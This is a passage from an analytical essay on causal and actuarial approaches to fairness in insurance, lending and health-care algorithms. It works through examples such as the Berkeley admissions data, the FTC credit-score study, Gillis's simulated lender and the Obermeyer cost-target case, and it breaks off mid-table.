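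Someone must also choose a baseline. The insurer can remove the occupation effect by taking $20 off men's premiums or by adding $20 to women's, but it collects less money in the first case and more in the second. One method for full counterfactual fairness listed in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids favouring either group by averaging the actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by group size. If half the drivers are men, the average man and the average woman would both pay $345.

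### Which paths to allow

Kilbertus and colleagues offer a simpler scheme than judging every path. The analyst may label a variable as resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. On what they call the sceptical view, any path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has labelled a proxy. If the insurer labels mileage as resolving and labels nothing else, the sceptical view forbids the occupation path, while the benevolent view permits both paths. The choice of view therefore determines who must argue about the paths nobody has considered, and a model with hundreds of features will have many.

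Under the benevolent view, the insurer may keep a proxy in the model as long as it has no overall influence on the predictions. Formally, the distribution of predictions must be the same under do(proxy = p) and do(proxy = p′). Suppose each extra point on the proxy raises another feature by β, and the model gives that feature a weight of λ. Giving the proxy a weight of −λβ then cancels its influence.

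The business necessity defence in American law resembles a resolving variable. An employer or lender can sometimes use it to justify a practice that burdens a protected group by showing that the business needs the practice. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, express this defence in terms of causal paths. They associate disparate treatment, the legal theory that prohibits treating people differently because of a protected attribute, with the direct path from attribute to decision. For disparate impact, they measure how much of the gap between groups runs through mechanisms that business necessity does not cover.

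Their approach builds on work by Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim, who divide an observed gap into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through mediators, and a spurious part that comes from shared causes. In Di Bello and colleagues' example, the county where Muslims happen to be younger than Christians would show a spurious gap, since religion does not affect age. A company then has to say whether it defends the spurious part too.

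The statistical test a company should pass also depends on how many causal paths it may defend as business necessity. Statistical parity requires the same distribution of predictions in each group, while predictive parity requires that a given prediction correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in each group. The two usually conflict. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) treats them as the ends of a spectrum, with the appropriate test moving closer to predictive parity as business necessity covers more paths.

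*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction between weak and strong business necessity. Suppose members of one group have a 51% chance of repaying, members of another have a 49% chance, and a bank approves everyone above 50%. The bank approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second, so a two-point gap in risk becomes a 100-point gap in approvals. Under weak necessity, the bank may pass on the difference in risk along a defended path but may not enlarge it by applying a cut-off. Strong necessity would permit the larger gap. The distinction is useful because a lender could have an excellent causal account of a feature and still cause most of the harm through its threshold.

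### The Berkeley admissions

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the figures in 1975, and writers on causal fairness have returned to them ever since. In the six largest departments the gap was wider, at 14 percentage points:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
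|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Sex may affect admission directly, and it may also affect the choice of department, which affects admission.

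If both the direct path and the path through choice of department count as discrimination, women were at a 14-point disadvantage. If the path through choice of department is acceptable, only the direct effect matters, and the disadvantage disappears. Had the departments admitted women at the men's rates, 30.2% of the women would have got in, against the actual 30.4%, so on this calculation the direct effect favours women by 0.1 points. Had women applied to each department in the same proportions as men and kept their own admission rates, 51.6% would have got in, against 44.5% of the men, a direct effect of 7.1 points in women's favour. The two estimates differ because women did much better than men in department A, where few women applied.

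No statistic can determine which verdict is right. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as acceptable because it is the applicant's own. Bickel and colleagues were less comfortable with that because they thought upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. An admissions office might reasonably answer that it cannot correct for these earlier influences, but a university that decides how many places each field gets bears more responsibility.

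The absence of a gap can also mislead. Nabi and Shpitser invent a labour market in which employers hire 6% of men with a criminal conviction and 20% of men without one; for women the rates are 1% and 5%. Overall, though, they hire 6.0% of applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without, because nearly all the convicted applicants are men, whom the employers prefer. If convictions were assigned at random, the overall rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more broadly that a test using only the joint distribution of the data cannot in general determine whether a prediction depends on a forbidden path, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving.

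### What it takes to estimate a path

The Berkeley calculation uses what statisticians call the mediation formula. Let a stand for women, a′ for men and d for a department. The direct effect is

Σ [P(admit | a, d) − P(admit | a′, d)] × P(d | a′),

where the sum runs over departments. The formula always returns a number, but the number is a causal effect only if several assumptions hold.

The causal graph must correctly show which variables affect which. After allowing for measured background factors, the protected attribute must share no causes with the mediator or the decision, and the mediator must share none with the decision. At Berkeley this would fail if, for example, the strongest women applied to department A. A person's outcome must also not depend on whether a value arose naturally or by intervention. The last and strangest assumption is that, once background factors are fixed,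 the decision a woman would get in a given department is independent of the department she would have chosen as a man. No experiment can check this directly, because no one can be observed both as a woman and as a man. People also dispute whether race or sex can be a cause at all.

Some causal paths can't be separated even when every relevant variable is measured. Suppose race affects where people live, and where they live affects both the length of their commute, which the insurer may use, and the quality of the local garage, which it may not. To separate the two paths, the analyst would have to treat the same driver as living in one place for the commute and in another for the garage. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes the standard graphical test for this problem, called the "recanting witness" because one variable would have to take two conflicting values, like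 a witness who changes their testimony.

When an effect cannot be estimated, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing common cause, estimating a larger set of paths that limits the forbidden one, or calculating upper and lower bounds. They reject a rival proposal to delete arrows from the causal diagram until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success". That seems right, since a company could otherwise pass an audit by assuming away inconvenient causal links.

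Their application shows how much the result depends on which paths are judged fair. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend, and assumed that race could fairly affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. They estimated that changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3, and refitted the model to keep this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. But if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, prior convictions reflect some of that bias, and the corrected model's predictions would still include it. They made the assumption only for illustration, but a court that used such a model would have to defend it.

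### Proxies that the attribute does not cause

Judging paths from a protected attribute works only if the problematic features lie on those paths. Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* that some do not. For example, a person's religion does not cause their parents' religion, but the parents' religion predicts it very well. Intervening on the applicant's religion would leave this feature unchanged, so a lender could use it freely and still satisfy counterfactual fairness.

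Kusner and colleagues had noticed the problem and suggested that the list of protected attributes should usually include the causes of those attributes, such as a mother's race. Silva stresses that the definition does not require this and that people have to decide whether to do it. Adding causes to the list deals with parents' religion, but it depends on somebody spotting every such feature.

The other case that Chockler and Halpern describe is harder to catch. A bank's system collects social media data showing which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion causes the celebrations, but in the bank's model the holidays are an input with no arrow leading to them, and the bank's staff may not know that the model uses them. If someone changed the entry for religion and ran the model again, the holidays would stay the same and so would the decision.

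Their remedy is to test inputs for information as well as for causal effects. The bank may ask a regulator to allow certain inputs, such as salary, despite their correlation with a protected attribute. The remaining inputs must then reveal almost nothing further about that attribute. Let S be the protected attribute, L the allowed inputs and D the others. For every combination of values with enough applicants to test, the regulator checks that

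|P(S = s | L = l) − P(S = s | D = d, L = l)| / sd(S) < ε,

where sd is the standard deviation and ε is a threshold that the regulator picks. The check has to cover combinations of inputs, because two features can reveal together what neither reveals alone. Owning a pet may be equally common among men and women, for instance, but it gives away a person's sex once salary is known if it goes with high salaries only among men.

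The regulator also has to see how the bank computes each input. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that converts salaries into its own units and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so that an allowed feature secretly encodes the applicant's sex. Finally, the regulator changes the protected attributes in each file, holds the allowed inputs fixed, and checks that the decision stays the same. The regulator can feasibly check the people who actually applied, but not every possible applicant, because 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2^1000 combinations.

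This largely closes the gap, but it brings back the correlation test, with its arbitrary threshold. A strict ε would leave the bank with few inputs, and a lenient one would let weak proxies through. Chockler and Halpern also worry that a bank with better software than its regulator could find combinations the regulator misses.

They describe another oddity of path-based rules in general. Suppose women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high values of both, and a bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody. If the regulator now allows salary, the system fails the test, because changing a woman's sex while holding her low salary fixed would raise her impulsivity, and the bank would refuse her. A defender of path-based rules can say that sex does influence the decision along a forbidden route and that another route happens to offset it, but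 it is hard to name anyone the bank has wronged.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is just equal rates

Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) is easy to check and needs no causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is effectively the same. If they are right, auditors could check for counterfactual fairness without causal graphs.

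Half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates. If predictions depend only on background factors, and those factors are distributed identically in every group, then predictions are too. The inference is valid, but it needs the second condition. In Di Bello and colleagues' county, a model based on age alone is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but its average predictions differ between Muslims and Christians. Silva likewise accepts this half of the argument only for the simplest causal graphs.

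The other half of the argument, which Silva disputes, is that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor with equal rates, treat its output as the hidden background factor, and observe that a prediction based on that factor cannot change when the attribute changes. Silva replies that calling the output a background factor does not make it one.

Silva's counterexample can be restated in terms of car insurance. Suppose an insurer sets premiums by how many standard deviations a driver's mileage is above or below the average for their own sex. Men and women then face the same spread of premiums. Let ρ be the correlation, across people, between the mileage a person would have as a woman and as a man. If mileage follows a normal distribution, a woman who is two standard deviations above the women's average would be expected to be 2ρ standard deviations above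 the men's average had she been a man. If ρ = 1, that is 2 and her premium would not change, but if ρ = 0.5, it is only 1. Nobody observes both mileages for one driver, so ρ cannot be estimated from data. Equal rates therefore guarantee counterfactual fairness only if we also assume that people would keep their rank if their sex changed.

Silva is right about the definition, but Rosenblatt and Witter's result still matters in practice. They say that it concerns someone who is free to choose the causal model, and a company preparing for an audit may be in that position. If nobody else examines the company's model, any system with equal rates can be certified as counterfactually fair.

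The claim is weaker against path-specific rules. If mileage is allowed, the average man in the insurance example still pays $40 more than the average woman, and if choice of department is allowed in a Berkeley audit, a 14-point gap is allowed too. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that training a model to equalize averages is almost never enough to control the separate effects, because a forbidden effect in one direction can offset another in the opposite direction.

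### Attempts to use paths in audits and law

A path-based audit needs somebody to draw the graph, and that may be the largest obstacle. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the work with a standard template. The analyst sorts variables into the protected attribute, its possible confounders, the mediators and the outcome, without drawing the arrows inside each group, and a software package estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The basic template treats all mediators as one block, so an insurer could learn from it that $60 of the gap is indirect but not that $40 of it comes from mileage.

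*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a way to stop companies from inventing a convenient causal graph after a complaint. A lender would publish a commitment to its graph before using the model, with each path marked as allowed or forbidden, and would attach a signed record to every decision. Auditors would then compute a "causal harm rate", the share of applicants whose decision would flip if the protected attribute changed along forbidden paths only. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applicants, the rate was zero when gender acted only through allowed features and 0.430 when the simulation included direct discrimination.

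However, when the researchers left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph, the measured rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, below their compliance threshold of 0.05. A lender that commits to the wrong graph would therefore pass, and a signature proves only that the graph has not changed since it was signed. The harm rate of 0.386 they report for age as a proxy for gender is also hard to interpret, because age does not depend on gender in their own equations, so the audit has no path through age to detect. The proposal to fix the graph in advance is sensible, but these simulations are weak evidence that the measure works.

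Causal paths are also harder to match to legal tests than the translation of business necessity suggests. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, criticise technical work for assuming that the true causal structure is known and for treating American law as universal. In British law, direct discrimination includes using a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, such as a statutory retirement age that differs for men and women, whatever the decision-maker's motive. This fits the idea of a forbidden path fairly well. Indirect discrimination fits less well, because a claimant has to show that a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage but does not have to prove why. The path would matter mainly when the defendant tries to justify the practice.

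European insurance law conflicts more directly with counterfactual fairness. Since 2012, a European Court of Justice ruling has barred insurers from charging individuals different premiums as a result of using sex as a risk factor. A premium of 315 + 10u + 50v satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it uses sex to work out u and v, and it charges a woman $40 more than a man who drives the same distance. An insurer that adopted it would probably break the law.

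## The case for predictive accuracy as enough

An actuary would object to charging a woman $40 more than a man who drives the same distance, unless the insurer expects her claims to cost $40 more. On the actuarial view, a rate is fair if it matches expected cost. Let Y be a driver's claims for the year and x the features the insurer knows. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the fair premium is

premium(x) = E(Y | X = x),

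the average claims of drivers with the same features. A stable correlation is enough to estimate this average, so the insurer needs no theory of why a postcode or a credit score matters.

American actuaries have written this view into their professional rules. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) covers risk classification, the sorting of people into groups by expected cost. Under the standard, rates are equitable, or fair, if differences between them "reflect material differences in expected cost". An actuary can show that a characteristic is related to cost by showing that the two are correlated, without establishing "a cause and effect relationship". The standard also lets common sense replace data in obvious cases, so an actuary may not need to demonstrate that people with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are riskier drivers. That exception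 is plausible only because everyone knows how poor eyesight causes crashes.

The 2005 text was still in force in 2026, but the profession may be moving away from accepting correlation alone. A draft revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would require a rational explanation, described in almost the same words the NAIC uses, but would not require proof of causation. Comments closed in May 2024, and the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a task force still working on the text.

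Insurers have defended the older position that correlation is enough. In March 2020 NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, objected to the NAIC's draft white paper on predictive models. "Correlation, not causation, is the cornerstone of actuarial justification", it wrote, adding that legislatures should decide whether to ban particular factors. The R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, had warned that causation is so hard to prove that requiring it could make modelling "untenable".

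NAMIC also quotes an actuarial text on how "ambiguous" it is to sort variables into causal and non-causal. Young drivers crash more because they lack experience, and very old drivers because their sight and reactions decline. Age is therefore causal only if earlier links in the chain count as well as the immediate cause. Mileage has the same problem, since distance leads to claims only by exposing a driver to traffic. A causal graph removes most of this ambiguity, because age and mileage both have a path of arrows to claims, while a credit score that only reflects prudence has none. Regulators therefore need to define "causal" before requiring a causal justification, but the ambiguity about age does little to justify using credit scores.

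### Subsidies and adverse selection

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of drivers of equal size. Expected costs are $400 a year per driver in the first group and $600 in the second, and one feature distinguishes the groups. If the insurer uses the feature, it charges $400 and $600. If it ignores the feature, it charges everyone $500, and each driver in the first group pays $100 a year to subsidise the second.

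A rival that uses the feature can offer low-risk drivers a premium of $420, which is $80 less than they pay now. Once half of them have switched, the first insurer has two high-risk customers for every low-risk one, and its average cost is (400 + 2 × 600)/3 = $533. It loses $33 on each policy and has to raise its price, which drives away more low-risk drivers. This is a form of adverse selection, in which people's choices leave an insurer with riskier customers than it priced for. The actuarial standard's main cautionary example is the assessment societies of the nineteenth century, which sold life insurance at rates that ignored age, and failed.

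The argument is strong against asking one insurer to give up a predictor, but weaker against a law that binds all insurers. Under such a law, no rival can use the feature to attract low-risk drivers. The remaining danger is that those drivers buy less cover, but their ability to do so is limited in car insurance because most states require liability cover and lenders usually require more. The FTC looked for adverse selection in its 2007 study of credit-based insurance scores. Low-risk drivers chose higher deductibles, so they paid more of any loss themselves, but this pattern remained when the FTC took scores into account. The FTC concluded that adverse selection might not be occurring, or that scores might not reduce it.

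R Street credits pricing models such as credit scores with shrinking the residual markets, the schemes that cover drivers whom no insurer will accept voluntarily. In the 1980s these schemes covered as many as half of insured drivers in some states, and by 2018 they had less than 0.1% of the market in 34 states. But when the FTC compared states that allowed credit scores with states that did not, it found that residual markets shrank by nearly the same amount in both groups in the late 1990s, so credit scores were probably not the main cause.

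The subsidy argument also has a gap, because the formula for a fair premium does not determine which features belong in x. Half the drivers in the $600 group might have expected costs of $500 and the other half $700. Charging them all $600 is fair given the first feature, but becomes a subsidy once the insurer discovers a second feature that separates the two halves. Even charging everyone $500 matches expected cost if the insurer knows nothing about its customers. Defenders of the argument therefore need a further principle, that insurers should use every reliable predictor they can get, and legislatures often reject that principle. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, note that the Affordable Care Act lets American health insurers vary premiums only by family coverage, area, age and smoking. Congress wanted healthy people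 to subsidise sick people under that law.

A better defence of accurate pricing is based on its consequences. The FTC argues that drivers who pay less than they cost to insure may own more cars than they would if they paid the full cost. But accurate prices could also lead high-risk drivers to go without insurance. Between 1996 and 2003, claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to other injury claims in states that allowed credit scores, and fell slightly in states that did not. The FTC could not measure the effect on car ownership. It also warned against relying on the uninsured-driver result, because scores had probably not yet affected most premiums when the trends in the two groups of states began to differ.

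### How well credit scores predict claims

The FTC's study covered 1.4 million car policies from five insurers with 27% of the American market. The researchers matched the policies to credit scores and, for a large subsample, to Social Security records of race and ethnicity. For income they used the median of each customer's neighbourhood. They then compared the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of customers, after the standard adjustments, for four types of cover:

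| Type of cover | Claims cost of lowest scorers relative to highest | The same, also controlling for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.7 | Slightly higher |
| Injury to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft and other damage to own car | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For the last three types of cover, between 78% and 92% of the low scorers' extra cost remained after controlling for race and income. The FTC treats the fall for theft with caution because its measure of local risk captured theft poorly. Scores also separated cheaper from costlier customers within each racial, ethnic and income group.

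Low scorers made more claims, but except in the theft category their claims were about the same size as other people's. They may crash more often or just claim more readily. Either costs the insurer money, so the difference does not matter to an actuary, though it matters a good deal to a driver who hears the score described as a measure of care.

The study also estimated that if premiums followed predicted risk, using scores would lower them for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and raise them for the other 41%, by a median of 16%. In ProgramBusiness' *Congress to Hear FTC Report on Credit-Based Insurance Scores on Friday*, a spokesman for the American Insurance Association, a trade group, welcomed the study because scores "reduce subsidization of bad risks by good ones".

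A less quoted result supports the actuarial case more directly. Insurers had set many, and probably most, of the premiums in the data without using scores. For every dollar of premium, they paid out 62 cents in claims to non-Hispanic white customers, 67 cents to Asians, 80 cents to African Americans and 81 cents to Hispanics. By the actuarial definition, African American and Hispanic customers were on average paying too little relative to other groups, and scores brought their premiums closer to the cost of their claims. The FTC did not establish why their claims were higher. Theft and other local conditions may explain some of the difference, and actuarial analysis cannot settle whether people should pay more because they live where car theft is common.

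### The critics and later evidence

Four consumer and civil-rights groups issued a joint statement against the study and, according to the Honolulu Advertiser, compared it to a government study of smoking that relied on data chosen by the tobacco industry. The complaint has some basis, since the policy data came from a larger set that insurers' trade associations had commissioned for an earlier study. The FTC did check its results against a separate claims database and again found that low scorers cost more, although the link was weaker for some types of cover in the following six months. But that database belonged to ChoicePoint, which produced the scores. The Texas insurance department reached similar conclusions with data from six insurers in 2004 and 2005, so the correlation itself is hard to doubt.

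The critics' other complaint was that nobody had explained the correlation. If insurers didn't have to explain correlations, the Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued, they could price by "any consumer characteristic, such as hair color". The existing actuarial standard would probably exclude hair colour, but only because hair can be dyed and the standard calls for characteristics that people cannot easily manipulate. If natural hair colour reliably predicted claims and insurers could verify it, a consistent defender of accuracy would have to call a surcharge based on it fair. The draft revision's ban on arbitrary relationships suggests that many actuaries would be reluctant to do so.

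Drivers tend to object that credit scores misjudge them as individuals. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) called it unfair to penalise people with spotless driving records for their credit scores. Customers in the lowest-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate in the highest-scoring tenth, but the great majority made no claim. The FTC concedes that scores make predictions worse for some safe drivers even as they improve predictions overall. Any imperfect predictor has this effect, including age and past accidents, so the objection applies specifically to credit scores only if it also relies on the lack of an explanation for why they predict claims.

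Darcy Steeg Morris, Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum studied one insurer's scores in 2017. According to Prince and Schwarcz's summary, the scores did not have a disparate impact by income and so were not acting as a proxy for it. That supports the defenders, although evidence from a single insurer is limited. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a study by the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, shows how heavily insurers now rely on scores. It used price tables that insurers had filed in Illinois, mostly in 2025. Depending on the insurer, customers in the worst score category paid between 1.37 and 2.77 times as much for injury liability cover as those in the best. The study covers prices, not claims, so it does not test how accurately the scores predict risk. The wide range still casts some doubt on the idea that each premium reflects the customer's true risk, though differences in scores and customers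 between insurers may account for some of it.

Some states have decided that predictive accuracy is not enough to justify using a feature. In 2007 the FTC reported that Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and that California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through rate regulation. New Jersey had dropped a similar ban. Maryland barred insurers from using credit history to price existing customers' policies, and Oregon barred them from using it to raise existing customers' rates. Georgia, Illinois and Utah let insurers use it only alongside other factors. Insurers in Illinois were still using credit scores in 2026, when Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias was campaigning for a ban.

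### When a model rebuilds what the law removed

Accuracy causes a different problem when a protected attribute predicts the target. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a learned model without access to the attribute will tend to reconstruct it from other inputs. They imagine a life insurer that may not use genetic information. Its model predicts earlier deaths for members of a certain Facebook group, so the insurer charges them more. The group campaigns for access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers, so it attracts many people with a family history of those cancers. Nobody at the insurer needs to know why the members die younger. If the insurer deletes the Facebook data, the model may reconstruct the same information from shopping or television habits.

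The argument can be put in one equation. Let a be the protected attribute and x the permitted features. The most accurate prediction from x alone is

E(Y | x) = Σ E(Y | x, a) × P(a | x),

where the sum runs over the values of a. The last term is the probability that a person with these features belongs to each group, so the best prediction includes a guess at the person's group. The guess drops out if E(Y | x, a) is the same for every a, which happens when the permitted features already capture whatever makes the attribute predictive. As x grows richer, the guess improves, but x also becomes more likely to capture the underlying reason.

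Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect the problem to last longest where the attribute is the cause, as with the gene for Huntington's disease. Sex predicts car claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have found care hard to measure. Models may have less use for guesses about sex as more drivers use devices that record sudden stops. An employer that needs tall workers could remove the incentive to guess at sex by asking applicants for their heights.

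Suppose a driver's expected claims are $300, plus $100 for high mileage, plus $100 for being a man. There are equal numbers of men and women, and three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women drive high mileages. If the law forbids the use of sex, an insurer using the most accurate model charges high-mileage drivers 300 + 100 + 0.75 × 100 = $475 and the rest 300 + 0.25 × 100 = $325. Of the $150 difference, $100 reflects the cost of high mileage and $50 is a charge for being more likely to be a man. Prince and Schwarcz think this defeats the law's purpose, because a legislature that bans the use of a predictive attribute usually wants to protect people from the result, however the insurer arrives at it.

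Defenders of accuracy can reply that a causal account would not have helped. High mileage causes claims, and the insurer can explain how, yet the model still overcharges for it. The example shows that a feature can both cause the outcome and act as a proxy, although Prince and Schwarcz write that a feature with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy. Because some models use 70,000 variables, they suggest requiring a plausible causal story only for those a model relies on most. That might stop a life insurer from pricing by hairstyle in applicants' photographs, but it would not remove the $50 overcharge.

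A statistical correction does remove it. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed the method in 2011, and Prince and Schwarcz call it promising. The insurer first fits the model with sex included, which gives mileage its proper weight of $100. It then sets sex to the population average, here 0.5, for every driver. High-mileage drivers pay $300 + $100 + $50 = $450, and the rest pay $350. The insurer collects the same total as before and does not have to explain why mileage matters.

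The distortion can also be measured, and for credit scores it was small. The FTC built one scoring model with controls for race, ethnicity and income, and 13 of its 15 variables were the same as in a model built without those controls. It built another using only the records of non-Hispanic white customers. Differences between racial groups could not have influenced that model, yet it predicted the claims of the whole sample about as well as the original. This is good evidence that credit scores do not work mainly by detecting race, but weaker evidence about today's models, which may use far more data than the 180 credit variables the FTC had.

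The correction is a problem for anyone who defends accuracy on principle, because it moves premiums further from costs. In the example, men cost $475 on average and pay $437.50 under the uncorrected model, but $425 after the correction. Women cost $325 and pay $375 after the correction. An insurer that accepts this larger subsidy from women to men because the law requires equal treatment can no longer object to subsidies as such. It also needs to know each past customer's protected attributes to fit the model. The FTC could match its policies to Social Security records, but an ordinary insurer cannot.

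## The case for testing outcomes rather than inputs

The insurer in the mileage example could remove the $50 overcharge without explaining why mileage matters. Gillis, a legal scholar who studies lending, takes this idea much further in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), arguing that regulators should stop vetting features and instead run the finished model on a set of borrowers to see what each group would pay.

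### Gillis's simulated lender

Regulators who vet inputs can require a lender to delete the protected attribute, to delete its proxies as well, or to use only features from an approved list. Requiring a causal account of every feature amounts to the third approach, because the lender has to leave out any feature it cannot explain. Gillis tested all three approaches on a simulated mortgage lender.

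The data come from unusually full records that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected on people who applied for mortgages in Boston in 1990. The records include race and about 40 other variables, but not who later defaulted, so Gillis simulated the defaults. He used a model that excluded race to predict which applications lenders had approved, then scaled its output to match published default rates. Gillis then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others.

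Deleting a protected attribute did not remove the information. The other variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median with an accuracy of 0.84, and whether an applicant was married with 0.9. Accuracy here means the chance that a model ranks, for example, a random married applicant above a random unmarried one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Ordinary mortgage variables also identified black applicants more accurately (0.86) than zip codes did (0.79), although zip codes are the textbook proxy for race. One sentence of the article seems to swap these two figures.

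Gillis next deleted race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because the model had fewer variables with which to tell any two borrowers apart.

The results on age and marital status are fairly reliable because they come from real applications. The racial gap in predicted risk is less reliable because the simulated defaults are based on lenders' decisions in 1990 and would carry over any bias in them. Even if an attribute can be reconstructed, a model may not do so. Gillis expects it mainly where the attribute itself is relevant to default, as age may be.

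Deleting race can even widen the gap between groups. In one of Gillis's examples, able people default less, ability is equally common in every group, and the lender sees only who went to college, apart from race. Suppose half of each group is able, and that 10% of able people default, compared with 30% of the rest. All the able white applicants went to college, but discrimination in admissions kept out half of the able minority applicants, and nobody else went. If the groups are the same size, a lender that ignores race finds that 26% of people who did not go to college default. It therefore predicts an average default rate of 18% for white applicants and 22% for minority applicants, though the true rate is 20% for both. A lender that uses race gets both averages right, but it charges a white applicant who did not go to college more than a minority applicant who did not, which may well be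 illegal. Gillis and Spiess, who first developed the mortgage simulation, likewise found that restricting a lender's inputs can do little to reduce disparities and can increase price gaps.

Limiting lenders to an approved list of features can also exclude borrowers. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. A lender limited to traditional features cannot serve many of them, though it might if it could use their rent payments. Some economists would allow only variables that belong in a theory of repayment, such as debt, income and wealth. Gillis replies that nobody knows the full theory. For example, research on microfinance suggests that borrowers who repay in public may default less because they worry about their reputations, and reputation is not one of those variables.

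Gillis also says that causal relationships cannot be identified in machine learning. That is true of a model trained only to predict, but investigators can use other evidence, as the FTC did when it compared old and new cars to test the maintenance explanation. The simulation supports the more modest conclusion that reviewing features one at a time can miss what they reveal together.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

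American health systems use prediction algorithms to identify patients whose complex needs call for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. Race was not an input, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The paper estimates that removing this disparity would raise the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

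The algorithm went wrong because its target was the cost of a patient's care, which it treated as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of treatment a year, but one receives only $7,000 of it. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would rank that patient as healthier.

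A reviewer who checked the inputs one by one could easily have approved them all. Diabetes, for example, does lead to higher medical bills, and the reason is easy to explain. Checking accuracy would not have helped either, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients with the same score on their illnesses, which the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

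Defenders of causal accounts can reasonably reply that they would have caught this by asking for an account of the target as well as the features. Someone who asked why some patients cost less than others might soon have thought of access to care. But the standards that regulators have written, such as the NAIC's rational explanation, apply to input variables. The case also applies only partly to insurance, because a hospital cares about illness and used cost as a substitute, whereas a car insurer has to pay the claims it predicts.

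*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. It also reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Checking a target doesn't have to take much data. The study of implicit and explicit biases compared three candidate targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

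### How an outcome test works

The auditor first chooses a measure of disparity, such as the difference between groups in approval rate, average price, or the refusal rate among people who would have repaid. This choice can determine the result. Black Americans are more likely to be refused a mortgage and also more likely to default on one. *Measuring Fairness* applies six common definitions of fairness to the US mortgage market and finds that they lead to very different conclusions. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results.

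The auditor also needs to know people's race. American mortgage lenders record it, but other lenders generally aren't allowed to ask, so auditors often estimate it from surname and address. Suppose 40% of the people with an applicant's surname are black and 60% are white, and that a black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is black are (0.4/0.6) × 3 = 2, or a probability of two-thirds. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each race. It also tends to misclassify black people in mostly white areas as white. If an insurer prices by postcode, a comparison based on such estimates will partly measure differences between areas rather than races.

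Gillis's version of the test can avoid this problem. The lender hands over its pricing rule, and the regulator applies it to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers, which can include race. The regulator can run the test before any real customer receives a price, and can keep the dataset secret so the lender cannot tune the rule to it.

The next step is to compare groups at equal risk. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

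| Risk of default | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 90% | 500 | 90% |
| High | 200 | 40% | 500 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 60% |

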